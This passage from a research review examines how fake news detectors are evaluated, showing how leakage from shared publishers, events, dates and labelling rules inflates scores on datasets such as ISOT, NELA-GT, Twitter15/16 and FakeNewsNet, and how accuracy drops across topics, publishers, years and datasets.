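For one such test, Verma divided ISOT by subject. The detectors trained on Reuters's political news and on fake articles with the subjects "News", "politics" and "left-news". They were tested on Reuters's world news and fake articles from the other three subjects. For another test, Verma divided the articles by date and used the latest 20% as the test set. The linear detector in these tests was the best of four that Verma had compared on the validation set.

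| Division of the data | Fake share of test set | Linear detector: F1 | Linear detector: average precision | DistilBERT: F1 | DistilBERT: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| By subject | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9475 | 0.2592 | 0.8711 |
| By date | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9964 | 0.9922 | 0.9999 |

The linear detector's F1 fell by 18.4 points on new subjects, mostly because fake articles made up a smaller share of the test set. That set had about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The detector caught 95% of the fakes, or about 1,250, and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the real articles, or about 530, so its precision was 70%. If the test set had been 46% fake, like the random test set, it would have had only about 1,530 real articles, and the same error rates would have produced about 85 false alarms and a precision of 94%. Verma tested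 this by drawing random subsets of the real articles, and F1 was 0.943.

The share of fake articles does not explain the remaining drop of about five points. The detector had become worse, since on the random split it had wrongly flagged only 0.6% of the real articles. Part of the problem was the decision threshold, which suited political news but was too low for world news. With the best threshold, F1 on the new subjects would have been 0.889. But Verma could find that threshold only because the test articles had labels, which a user would not have.

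Ranking ability fell less. AUC, which the share of fake items does not affect, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. Average precision fell to 0.948. It depends partly on the share of fake items, because a random ranking's average precision equals that share, although Verma treats it as unaffected by the change. But the test set in the split by date had almost the same share and average precision stayed at 0.996, so most of the fall probably reflects worse ranking.

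DistilBERT was the better detector on the random split but much worse than the other on new subjects. There it flagged nearly all the fakes but also about 77% of the real articles. Its F1 was 0.259, barely above the 0.213 it would have scored by labelling every article fake. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds and got an average F1 of 0.258. The validation set did not reveal the problem because it came from the training subjects, and the average F1 on it was 0.9999. Researchers who chose between the two detectors in the usual way would have picked DistilBERT.

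Verma's explanation is that a larger model learns the publishers' signatures more precisely and so loses more accuracy when they stop predicting the label. The results are consistent with this, but they come from one transformer with one set of training settings. The split by subject also changed several things at once, since a subject can correspond to a different section of a website or a different collection period. The test was lenient in one respect, because Reuters wrote the real articles in both the training and test sets. A detector that relies on Reuters's house style should do even worse on real articles from a publisher missing from its training data.

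Splitting by date hardly lowered the scores. With the share of fakes held constant, the linear detector's F1 was 0.991, the same as on the random split. Verma attributes this to house styles barely changing between 2016 and 2017. Splitting by date does not expose the shortcut on ISOT, though researchers often recommend it as a more realistic test.

### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma also trained the detectors on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, counting "half true" and better as real. The AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear detector and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would have been right 56.35% of the time.

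Verma points out that this test changed the kind of text as well as the source. LIAR's statements are far shorter than ISOT's articles, so some of the failure may come from length. LIAR is also hard for any detector that uses only the text. The logistic regression that Galli and colleagues trained on LIAR classified only about 63% of its statements correctly. The result shows that the ISOT detectors had learned almost nothing that helps to judge a claim on its own, but it doesn't show how they would do on full articles from other publishers.

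Verma's study is also limited because it covers a single corpus and its search for duplicates found only exact copies. Near-copies remain, such as lightly rewritten agency reports, so 19.4% is a lower bound and the "clean" score of 0.9814 may still be slightly too high. All the linear experiments together took about twelve minutes on one processor, and Verma recommends that anyone who uses such a dataset run the quickest of them, such as training on the subject field alone or on 1–2% of the articles.

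### Publishers that appear in both training and test sets

Earlier studies had used full articles to test the effect of unfamiliar publishers. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) used a balanced sample of NELA-GT-2018, in which every article takes its publisher's label. The study first split the articles into training and test sets at random. It then split them by publisher, so that no publisher appeared in both sets, and averaged the results over five such splits.

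| Detector | Input | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, no shared publishers | Accuracy, random split with shuffled publisher labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | Title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

Every detector lost more than ten points when tested on publishers it had not been trained on. For the last column, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the publishers, so "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything. A detector could do well only by recognising each publisher and memorising its label. RoBERTa was still right 95% of the time when it had the full article.

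The shuffled-label test shows that RoBERTa can memorise publishers, but not that it did so with the real labels. The 16.6-point drop in accuracy on new publishers is better evidence that it did. But its 80.4% accuracy there was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so part of what it learned carried over to new publishers. It did best on those whose articles resembled articles from training publishers with the same label.

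Across the five splits, RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which publishers were in the test set. A study that uses only one publisher-disjoint split could therefore report an accuracy that differs from the average by more than most models differ from each other.

Zhou and colleagues, like Verma, found that time mattered little. They trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019, and its accuracy showed no clear decline. They caution that a longer gap, or an event as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, might have a stronger effect.

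In 2020, Bozarth and Budak compared five published detectors in cross-validation, on later articles and on new publishers. The detector that relied most on specific words, a neural network on TF-IDF features, had an AUC of 0.97 on NELA-GT-2018 in cross-validation and 0.72 on new publishers. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted about 4,100 names and phrases that identify news sites, but they suggest that smaller habits still identified publishers, such as *The New York Times* calling the president "Mr.".

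A detector that used only measures of style and psychology was less affected. On a dataset about the 2016 election, its AUC was 0.80 in cross-validation, 0.82 on later articles and 0.73 on new publishers. The scores of two detectors that relied partly or wholly on who shared an article also changed little. The ranking of the five detectors therefore depended on the test, and cross-validation alone favoured those that were best at learning publishers' habits.

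Bozarth and Budak also found that, on new publishers, all five detectors wrongly flagged credible conservative sites more often than credible liberal ones, and four of the five flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. The gap between conservative and liberal sites was 40 points for a detector based on users' likes and shares and 10 points for the style-based detector, which had a slightly lower F1 (0.39 versus 0.42). One explanation they offer is that the training data had few liberal fake news sites, so the detectors learned to associate fake news with conservative sites. Another is that some conservative outlets did repeat false stories, in which case the publisher-level labels would be partly at fault.

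### One event on both sides of the split

In datasets of social media posts, a shared event is the equivalent of a shared publisher. The posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 were collected by searching for keywords for each event, so a keyword can reveal the label that all the posts about an event share. The largest event in Twitter15, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 posts, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. Wu and Hooi used about two-thirds of the posts for training and 22.5% for testing, so a random split would put around 54 of the 80 posts in the training set and 18 in the test set. A detector that had learned to label any post containing "paul walker" as true would get nearly all of the 18 right.

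Wu and Hooi compared random splits with splits in which no event appeared in both the training and test data. They trained eight models, four based on the text and four on how posts spread, and averaged 20 runs of each. The task has four labels (true, false, unverified and non-rumour), so random guessing is about 25% accurate.

| Dataset | Events | Posts | Accuracy of the eight models, random split | Accuracy, separate events |
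|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 298 | 1,490 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 182 | 818 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 9 | 973 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

Other researchers found similar drops on PHEME. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) reports an F-score of 77.4% for its detector on a random split, 37.5 points higher than when the training and test sets covered different events. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021) reports a macro F1 of 87.7% for RoBERTa on a random split of the five largest PHEME events, but 29.0% when the model was trained on four of them and tested on the fifth, the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

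Leakage explains only part of this drop. A detector trained on only four events has little chance to learn what rumours have in common, and the mix of true, false and unverified posts differs from event to event. With hundreds of training events, it might do better on new ones. An earlier detector lost less than RoBERTa in the same comparison, falling from 66.7% to 51.3%, so it did worse than RoBERTa on the random split but better on a new event.

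Copies of posts make the problem worse. Pelrine and colleagues found a false tweet about the father of Steve Jobs, the Apple co-founder, 12 times in Twitter16, plus five near-copies, so almost every tweet there containing "steve" is labeled false. They also found that no true tweet in either dataset mentions Clinton or Trump.

### Dates that give away the label

Twitter numbered its posts chronologically, so the first digits of a tweet's ID show its approximate posting time. Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest on only the first two or three digits, with no data on the text, users or shares. On Twitter15, it reached a macro F1 of 80.1%, compared with 91.0% for the best published detector and 25% for guessing. On Twitter16, it came close to the best published result.

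Dates help a detector predict the label because the compilers collected the classes at different times. *It's about Time* (2023) found that the rumours and non-rumours in Twitter16 and in the Chinese Weibo dataset do not overlap in time, so a plain chronological split would put only one class in the test set. The paper instead sorts each class by date separately and tests on the latest 20% of each. This separates older from newer items within each class, but if all rumours come from one period and all non-rumours from another, a detector can still tell them apart by period.

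FakeNewsNet has a milder form of the same flaw. Pelrine and colleagues classified its tweets by their ID digits and reached an F1 of 77.3% on the PolitiFact half and 66.2% on the GossipCop half, where guessing gives 50%. The best detectors reached 92.8% and 91.0%, so most of their advantage over guessing on GossipCop must come from something other than the ID digits. On PHEME, classifying by ID digits gave 43.5%, compared with 26.8% for guessing.

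The 2025 audit by Thibault and colleagues repeated this test on more datasets and confirmed an extreme problem in Twitter15 and Twitter16. It also flagged ISOT. One reason, Verma found, is that 2,926 of ISOT's fake articles date from outside the period its real articles cover. A date can therefore be a strong clue to whether an ISOT article is fake. Splitting ISOT by date still barely lowers the scores, but Verma ran that split only on the period both classes share.

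Thibault and colleagues also trained a random forest on the 40 most common words of each dataset and flagged 12 datasets in which these words predicted the labels too well. In TruthSeeker, nearly all tweets that name a politician other than Trump are labelled false, as are those with "vaccines" or "michigan", while those with "marijuana" or "wealth" are labelled true. PHEME passed this test, yet detectors fail on it when they are trained and tested on different events, so a dataset can pass and still give high scores that do not carry over to new events.

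Pelrine and colleagues suggest that compilers could repair a dataset by keeping the fake posts, which are harder to find, and replacing the real posts with others from the same weeks.

### Familiar users and comments that contain the verdict

Detectors that use social context can also learn which accounts shared fake stories in the training data and recognise them in the test set. To examine this, *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection* (2026) sorts test posts from Fakeddit and GossipCop into those with more than half of their users already in the detector's graph of interactions, those with fewer, and those with none. On GossipCop, adding evidence about users raised accuracy by 3%. The separate groups help show how much of such a gain comes from recognising accounts, which a single average cannot show.

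An account's record is fair evidence if it existed before the story appeared. A random split breaks this condition because the training set may contain stories that the account shared months after the test story. Xiao and Mayer (2023) see a related problem in *SoK*, their updated review of 248 papers. Datasets such as LIAR include credibility scores for speakers, which summarise earlier verdicts. These scores would reveal part of the answer if they included the verdict on the statement under test.

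Comments can contain the verdict a detector is meant to predict. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) studies replies to posts on X, where users can write and rate corrections called Community Notes. Of 1,740 replies that included a link to check the claim, half appeared before anyone had written a note, and 80% before X displayed one. In a comparison of 100 posts without notes and 100 posts with notes that X never displayed, fact-checking comments made up 1.5% of the replies in the first group and 20% in the second.

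A program could separate these two groups fairly well by counting replies that call the post false. It would be finding posts that other people had already debunked, which is useful for a platform with a backlog but is not early detection. *FauxWard* (2021), which describes a detector that uses comments to identify misleading picture posts, reports that the detector's score rose steadily as the window for comments grew from one hour to five days. A study that uses every comment collected over months would report a score at the high end of this trend, when the replies are most likely to include the verdict.

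### Selection in FakeNewsNet and picture datasets

In some datasets, the choice of stories reveals the labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the titles in FakeNewsNet and got an accuracy of about 78%, while a BERT-based model with the full article reached 81%. The words that pointed most strongly to unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". True gossip also names celebrities, but GossipCop mostly checked suspicious stories, so the names became associated with fake news. About a quarter of all FakeNewsNet articles are fake, so unless Zhou and colleagues balanced the classes, always answering "real" would have scored about 75%, close to the accuracy of the model trained on titles.

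In datasets that pair text with pictures, a detector may need only one of the two. On Fakeddit, Zhou and colleagues' logistic regression on word counts reached 86.9%, slightly more than the 86.4% that the dataset's compilers had reported for BERT. One of its strongest words was "psbattle", a tag from a photo-editing forum. Fakeddit labels posts by forum, so recognising the forum is nearly enough to predict the label. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) argues that such imbalances between text and pictures are common in multimodal benchmarks. It proposes a way to measure them for each item and applies it to Fakeddit and to MMFakeBench, a synthetic dataset. If the text alone gives away the label, a combined detector's high score is not evidence that it compares the text with the picture.

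### When the publisher or later evidence is a fair clue

Some researchers argue that not every signal about the source is a flaw. People judge a post partly by who wrote it, and a publisher with a long record of false stories is more likely to publish another. Wu and Hooi showed that existing detectors do badly on new events, then built one that collects each account's posts and learns the account's writing style and stance. They found that for most accounts in Twitter15, almost all the posts have the same label. On events not seen in training, their detector's accuracy was about 14% higher on average than the best competitor's.

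This is a real improvement in a harder test, but leakage could still explain part of it. Even when the training and test data cover different events, the same accounts can appear in both. Wu and Hooi show that the compilers of Twitter16 collected posts with different labels from different sources, so an account's consistent label may partly reflect where the compilers found its posts. A fair test would use accounts whose records date from before the story and whose posts the compilers did not choose by label.

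Memorising publishers' reputations also doesn't help with the sites where a detector would be most useful, namely new sites and those with few labelled articles. Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform can block known unreliable sites with a simple list.

A similar dispute concerns evidence from after a story's publication. *RAEGNet* (2026), which describes a detector that retrieves outside evidence, removes any item that states the verdict, for example with words such as "debunked", "rumor" or "fact check" or their Chinese equivalents. It keeps official documents, later investigations and timelines, on the grounds that the detector still has to compare them with the claim. This is reasonable for checking a claim at any time, but later documents do not exist on the day a story appears, so a score that depends on them would be too high for a detector meant to judge stories that day.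 *RAEGNet* keeps the evidence from before and after publication in separate sets, so researchers can measure how much difference the later evidence makes.

Verma also argues that the audit does not prove that detection is impossible or that earlier studies made up their numbers, since anyone who repeats those studies' tests will get similar results. On new subjects, the linear detector ranked the fake article above the real one in 98.7% of pairs, and even DistilBERT, which was useless at its own threshold, would have reached an F1 of 0.80 with a better one. Researchers with a few hundred labelled articles from the new subjects could recover much of the lost performance by moving the threshold. This would not work for LIAR, where the ranking was close to random.

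## How accurate are detectors on news from other datasets, topics, publishers, periods and platforms?

Detectors usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar news, and the size of the loss depends on what has changed. In the largest experiment so far, a detector lost little accuracy on news from later years and about a new event, but much more on news from unfamiliar kinds of publisher. Switching to a dataset with different labelling rules has caused some of the largest losses, even when both datasets cover the same subject and months.

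Many papers use "cross-domain" for any change of dataset, topic, publisher, period or platform. Braz and Digiampietri, in *Detecção de Fake News em Domínios Cruzados*, reviewed 30 such studies and found that "domain" meant a language in some, a topic such as health or celebrities in others, and a single event such as COVID-19 in others. Scores from such different tests are not comparable, so the most informative experiments change one thing at a time.

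### A dataset that separates the kinds of shift

Verhoeven and colleagues built a dataset called misinfo-general for this purpose. It combines the six NELA editions from 2017 to 2022, which held 7.2 million articles in total. After relabelling the publishers and removing duplicates and unreadable texts, the team had 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They counted a publisher as unreliable if Media Bias/Fact Check classed it as a questionable source, a conspiracy or pseudoscience site, or satire. To make publishers harder to recognise, they replaced Twitter handles, web addresses and publishers' mentions of themselves with placeholders.

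They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends less than F1 on the share of fake items:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Guessing gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector that catches 450 of 500 fakes and wrongly flags 30 of 500 real articles has an accuracy of 92% and an MCC of 0.84. If the two classes are equally large and the detector makes equally many errors on each, MCC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an MCC of 0.46 corresponds to an accuracy of 73%.

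The detector was DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Verhoeven and colleagues kept nearly all its pre-trained weights fixed and trained mainly the output layers. For each kind of shift, they trained it on articles that lacked some feature, such as a topic, then compared its scores on similar articles and on articles that had the feature.

| What was new in the test articles | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on new articles | Change |
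|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| An event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

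Even without any shift, the score is modest compared with the 96.9% accuracy that RoBERTa reached on a random split of NELA-GT-2018 in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The thorough cleaning probably explains part of the difference, since it removed many clues to the publisher. The fixed weights may also contribute, because they left the detector less able to adapt.

The articles are still labelled by publisher. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles, chosen to cover all classes of publisher, and judged only 30 of them likely or almost certain to be non-credible. The scores therefore measure how well the detector recognises articles from unreliable publishers, not how well it recognises false articles. Verhoeven and colleagues assume that a shift which hurts one ability also hurts the other. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

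### Later years and new events

Detectors are likely to become less accurate over time because news constantly introduces new people, places and words, and a detector based on word counts ignores any word that was not in its training articles. The association between a familiar name and fake news can also change. If a politician appears mostly in fake stories one year and mostly in real ones the next, a weight fitted in the first year produces errors in the second. Earlier studies reviewed by Verhoeven and colleagues found that performance dropped quickly on later events.

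In misinfo-general, detectors lost an average of 0.13 on years other than the one they were trained on, but they lost much less on most years. Detectors trained on any year from 2018 to 2022 had an MCC of 0.37 to 0.47 on the other years in that range. For example, the one trained on 2020 scored 0.47 on articles from 2021 and 0.45 on those from 2022. These detectors scored only 0.26 to 0.34 on articles from 2017.

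The time gap alone cannot explain this, because detectors trained on 2018 news did worse on 2017 (0.29) than on 2022 (0.37), although 2017 is closer in time. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect differences between the NELA editions. The scores also closely follow the overlap in publishers between years, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of time comes from changing publishers.

To test the detector on a new event, Verhoeven and colleagues removed every article with words related to COVID-19 from the training data and used those articles as the test set. The news in DeBERTa's pre-training data also ended in February 2019, before the pandemic. The detector still did slightly better on the COVID-19 articles than on the rest. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had about everything else.

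This transfer was successful but limited, because the same publishers could appear in both the training and test data, and each article's label came from its publisher. The detector could succeed by recognising a familiar writing style, without judging any claim about the virus. On social media posts, where the labels belong to individual events, detectors that had done well on a random split of Twitter15 fell below 43% on new events. Performance therefore drops much less on a new event when the detector can still rely on the publisher.

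### New topics and new publishers

To test a detector on new topics, Verhoeven and colleagues used an algorithm to sort articles into thousands of events and then into ten broad topics. They trained the detector on the larger topics and tested it on the smallest ones. MCC fell by 0.08, mostly because the detector did worse on unreliable articles. Vocabulary differs between topics, and the signs that separate reliable from unreliable coverage may differ too. For example, a miracle cure is a warning sign in health news, but the detector would need other signs in sports news.

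To test the detector on new publishers, they held out the publishers with the fewest articles, which together made up about a fifth of the data. MCC fell by 0.10, less than they had expected. One of their two explanations is that averages over articles hide poor results on small publishers, because large ones contribute most of the articles. Their analysis by publisher supports this. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct label by 1.91, so a publisher with 1,000 training articles had about 3.6 times the odds of one with ten. If the detector labelled 60% of the small publisher's articles correctly, that would correspond to about 85% for the large one.

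The other explanation is that the training data covered enough different publishers for the detector to learn something that applies to new ones. To test this, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment but trained on only the one, two or three most prolific publishers of each class. They kept the same test publishers, and each training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. With one publisher per class, the gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to an average of 0.5. It shrank as they added publishers.

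Guessing gives an MCC of 0, so a gap of 0.5 means that the detector probably scored at least 0.5 on familiar publishers, higher than when it was trained on the full set of publishers. Less varied training data thus raised the detector's score in a held-out test but made it less accurate on new publishers. Datasets with few publishers, such as ISOT, would therefore gain more from new publishers than from more articles.

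Verhoeven and colleagues also tested how well the same model could name each article's publisher after the cleaning. It reached an MCC of 0.18, and its F1, averaged over all publishers, was only 0.04, so it could recognise only the most prolific ones. By contrast, in Zhou and colleagues' test with shuffled labels, RoBERTa labelled 95% of articles correctly by memorising publishers. The comparison is not exact, because naming one of hundreds of publishers is harder than remembering which of two labels each one had, and because Zhou and colleagues adjusted all of RoBERTa's weights. Still, cleaning and variety appear to have made it harder for detectors to rely on recognising publishers.

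### Unfamiliar politics and unfamiliar kinds of unreliable site

Detectors lost the most when a whole class of publisher was missing from their training data. A detector trained without left-leaning publishers lost 0.19 on them, and one trained without right-leaning publishers lost 0.37. Both losses were far larger than the loss on new publishers in general. Left- and right-leaning publishers write about different people and subjects, and a detector can easily mistake one side's vocabulary for a sign of unreliability.

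The right-leaning case is worse partly because most of the unreliable publishers lean right, so removing them takes away most of the examples of unreliable news. Verhoeven and colleagues aimed for the same share of unreliable articles in every test, but judging by the F1 scores, they seem not to have quite achieved it here. On familiar articles, F1 was 0.95 for reliable news and 0.58 for unreliable news, a pattern typical of data with few unreliable articles. On right-leaning publishers, F1 fell to 0.60 and 0.26. Some of the loss may therefore come from the changed mix of reliable and unreliable articles rather than from the publishers' politics.

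The detector's accuracy differed between political sides even when it had trained on all of them. The team estimated that it correctly labelled 93% of a typical reliable publisher's articles if the publisher was in the political centre, 86% if it leaned left and 79% if it leaned right. Bozarth and Budak had found the same bias against credible conservative sites with other detectors and older data.

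Leaving out conspiracy and pseudoscience sites made almost no difference, but leaving out questionable sources lowered performance by 0.20. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable sources deliberately imitate reliable news, while conspiracy sites tend to write about separate subjects and are easier to recognise. A detector that has learned to recognise questionable sources can apparently also recognise conspiracy sites, but the reverse is not true.

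### Four datasets about the same election

Misinfo-general uses one labelling rule throughout, so it cannot show what happens when the rule changes. Hoy tested this with four datasets centred on the 2016 US election: ISOT, Kaggle's "Fake News", Kaggle's "Fake or Real" (6,256 articles) and an older version of FakeNewsNet (422 articles). Hoy combined eight algorithms with five kinds of features, including word counts, BERT embeddings and measures of style. This gave 37 detectors per dataset rather than 40, because the LSTM works only with embeddings. Hoy trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other three.

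In cross-validation within a dataset, most detectors scored above 85% on the three larger datasets, and many reached 99% on ISOT, but they scored only 48% to 62% on FakeNewsNet. The results for one of the two Kaggle datasets are doubtful, because 25 of the 37 detectors have the same accuracy, precision, recall, specificity and F1 on both, to two decimal places. Datasets of such different sizes are unlikely to produce identical scores, so Hoy probably copied part of one table into the other.

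On other datasets, the LSTM averaged 45% accuracy and each of the other seven algorithms averaged 48% or 49%. Each figure in the table is an average over the 37 detectors. The results for individual pairs of datasets differ from what these averages suggest, which is that all detectors did slightly worse than guessing and that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant.

| Trained on | Tested on ISOT | Tested on "Fake or Real" | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on "Fake News" |
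|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | | 59% | 53% | 43% |
| "Fake or Real" | 65% | | 56% | 31% |
| FakeNewsNet | 61% | 61% | | 43% |
| "Fake News" | 35% | 30% | 47% | |

Accuracy is below 50% for every pair that includes Kaggle's "Fake News" and above 50% for every other pair. Bad luck cannot explain an accuracy of 30%, because a program that guessed would almost always score between 48% and 52% on the 6,256 articles of "Fake or Real". A detector that is wrong 70% of the time is applying a strong pattern the wrong way round. Some detectors based on BERT embeddings had an accuracy of only 15% on another dataset, so reversing their verdicts would have raised it to 85%.

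Hoy attributes the low scores to topical bias, meaning that the same names go with fake news in one dataset and real news in another. A simpler explanation is that some labels were reversed, because datasets use 0 and 1 differently. A label of 1 means unreliable in Kaggle's "Fake News", according to the field list on GitHub, but real in WELFake, according to the data description, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*. A researcher who reads 1 as "real" in every dataset would therefore reverse all the labels in Kaggle's "Fake News".

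Cross-validation would not reveal this mistake, because the training and test labels would be reversed together and the detector would still match them. It would show up only in a test on another dataset, where it would push the scores below 50%, as happened here.

Hoy's lists of influential words also suggest that the labels in "Fake News" are reversed. For each dataset, Hoy took 100 articles and counted which words most influenced a logistic regression. In ISOT and "Fake or Real", "Hillary" was a sign of fake news, and words such as "Washington" and "president" were signs of real news. In "Fake News", "Hillary" and "Clinton" were signs of real news, and "Mr", "Ms", "president" and "percent" were among the signs of fake news. "Mr" and "Ms" are typical of *The New York Times*, and it would be odd for a dataset to treat that style as a mark of fabrication. "Breitbart" is on the same list as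 "Mr", which fits with reversed labels only if the compilers counted that conservative site as reliable. The compilers did not explain how they chose their sources.

The evidence that the labels were reversed is strong but not conclusive. Counting the labels in the Kaggle file could settle this. Hoy reports 10,413 real articles and 10,387 fake ones, so if 10,413 articles in the file are labelled 1, the labels were reversed.

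Without "Fake News", the six remaining pairs average 59%. If the labels of "Fake News" were reversed, correcting them would bring its six pairs to an average of 62%, close to the others. Either way, detectors that scored far above 85% on familiar data were right only about 60% of the time on another dataset about the same election. This is still a severe drop, though the result is better than the overall average, which is near chance.

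The correction also affects Hoy's comparison of features. Style measures had the highest average accuracy on other datasets, 52%, compared with 47% to 49% for the other features, and their results varied least. But if the labels were reversed in half of the tests, a feature that transferred well would score far above 50% in one half and far below it in the other. Style measures could have ranked first because they carried little information about whether an article was fake.

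The four datasets cover the same subject and period, so new topics and the passage of time cannot explain most of the drop in performance. Differences in publishers and labelling rules are more likely causes. A detector trained on ISOT has learned to recognise Reuters, which helps little on FakeNewsNet, where fact-checkers supplied the labels. Results on FakeNewsNet are harder to interpret, because even detectors trained on it did hardly better.

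### From publishers' reputations to fact-checkers' verdicts

In the next experiment, Hoy deliberately used training and test data with different labelling rules. The training data were about 21,000 articles from 2020 and 2021, which NELA had labelled by publisher. Hoy took at most 285 articles from each publisher, then discarded pages that were no longer available. The test data were links shared on Facebook that a fact-checking organisation had rated individually. After each of ten rounds of training, Hoy tested the detectors on 500 fake and 500 real articles from the Facebook collection.

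Detectors based on word counts or embeddings scored 81% to 99% in cross-validation and 60% to 70% on the Facebook articles. The best was a small neural network using TF-IDF features. Scores fell by about 28% on average even though the training data covered 168 publishers, so limiting each publisher's share did not prevent the drop.

Part of this loss may come from how Hoy extracted the text. To handle different website layouts, the program kept all text on a page, including menus and other elements around the article. This extra text differs between websites but barely changes within one, so it probably made publishers easier to recognise in cross-validation. The test articles were also probably harder to classify than everyday news, because fact-checkers mostly examine doubtful stories, which makes the 500 real articles harder to tell from the fake ones. Accuracy on a random sample of Facebook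 links could be higher.

### When transfer works in one direction only

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, tested XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer pre-trained on 100 languages, on two collections of Urdu news. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, both classes average about 160 to 170 words. The detector trained on Ax-to-Grind had an accuracy of 92.9% on held-out articles from that collection. On Notri-Fact, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, and its accuracy was 50.1%. When trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind, the model had an accuracy of 77.3%.

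Haroon's explanation is that the detector had learned to treat long articles as fake, and every article in Notri-Fact is long compared with those in Ax-to-Grind. Length doesn't distinguish real from fake articles in Notri-Fact, so a detector trained on it had to use the words. This fits the results well, but Haroon's check of it is weak. Haroon cut the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words, and accuracy hardly changed (92.2%). But real articles average 35 words, so many of them would still be shorter than the fake ones after the cut. A better check would have been to train the detector on the shortened articles and test it on Notri-Fact.

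Haroon also found accuracies of about 50% when detectors were trained on ISOT and tested on WELFake, and vice versa. The accuracies are safer to rely on than the study's F1 scores, some of which are wrong. Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for a program that labels everything in a balanced dataset fake, but the correct value is 0.33.

These results show that a single cross-dataset test can mislead. If Haroon had only tested training on Notri-Fact and evaluating on Ax-to-Grind, the detector would have seemed to lose about 18 points. Testing only in the opposite direction would have made the same method look useless.

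### Claims without clues in the wording

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) introduces two datasets, built from collections of questions and answers, that remove most of the surface differences between true and false items, so a detector needs knowledge of the facts to tell them apart. Existing detectors scored up to 39.8% lower on them than on AntiVax, a standard dataset about vaccines, and did only slightly better than guessing. These detectors rely on wording, which helps little when true and false items are worded alike. The same paper shows a sharp drop for DeBERTa when its training and test data come from different datasets. Verma found a similar result when detectors trained on ISOT's articles were tested on LIAR's short statements.

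Detectors can transfer better between datasets of claims if they draw on knowledge that a language model already has. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a direction in the numbers a language model computes internally while processing claims that separates true from false claims in one dataset, then uses that direction to classify claims from another. Between the datasets LIAR and FACTORS, accuracy was 5–10% lower than within each dataset. From a third dataset, AVeriTeC, to FACTORS, it was up to 20% lower for some models, while results from AVeriTeC to LIAR were inconsistent and sometimes slightly better than within the dataset.

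The paper suggests that LIAR and FACTORS transfer better because they consist only of statements and have balanced labels. Larger models also tended to lose less. But accuracy can still be low when the relative loss is small, and detectors that use only the text of LIAR's statements rarely get far above 60% accuracy on them.

### Other languages

A detector based on word counts cannot work in a new language, because almost none of the words are in its vocabulary. Multilingual transformers are pre-trained on many languages, so they give a word and its translation similar embeddings, and a pattern learned in English can in principle apply to Chinese. But the news still comes from different publishers, mentions different public figures and follows different writing habits.

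Researchers have tested detectors across languages much less than across other kinds of shift. Braz and Digiampietri found that English and Chinese datasets dominate cross-domain research, and that only two of the 30 studies they reviewed covered a wider range of languages. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a 2026 survey, reports that detectors trained on widely used languages performed substantially worse on regional Indian languages.

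*MANTIS* (2026) includes a cross-language test that is hard to interpret. The detectors are versions of Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights, fine-tuned on English articles about politics or celebrities from FakeNewsNet. The test uses 1,350 Chinese items from the Weibo21 dataset, which are spread evenly over nine topics. Half of the items are fake.

Language, platform and topic all change in this test, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes to a drop in performance. A detector trained on political or celebrity news may do poorly on the other topics in any language. Translating the test items into English and running the detector on both versions would better isolate the effect of language, because any difference between the two scores would come from language or translation errors.

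### Other platforms

Platforms differ in the length and style of posts and in the information available to a detector. On Telegram, a messaging service, users forward messages between channels. *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025) uses records of these forwards in a graph neural network that classifies German-language messages. This detector had an MCC of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for one that used only the text.

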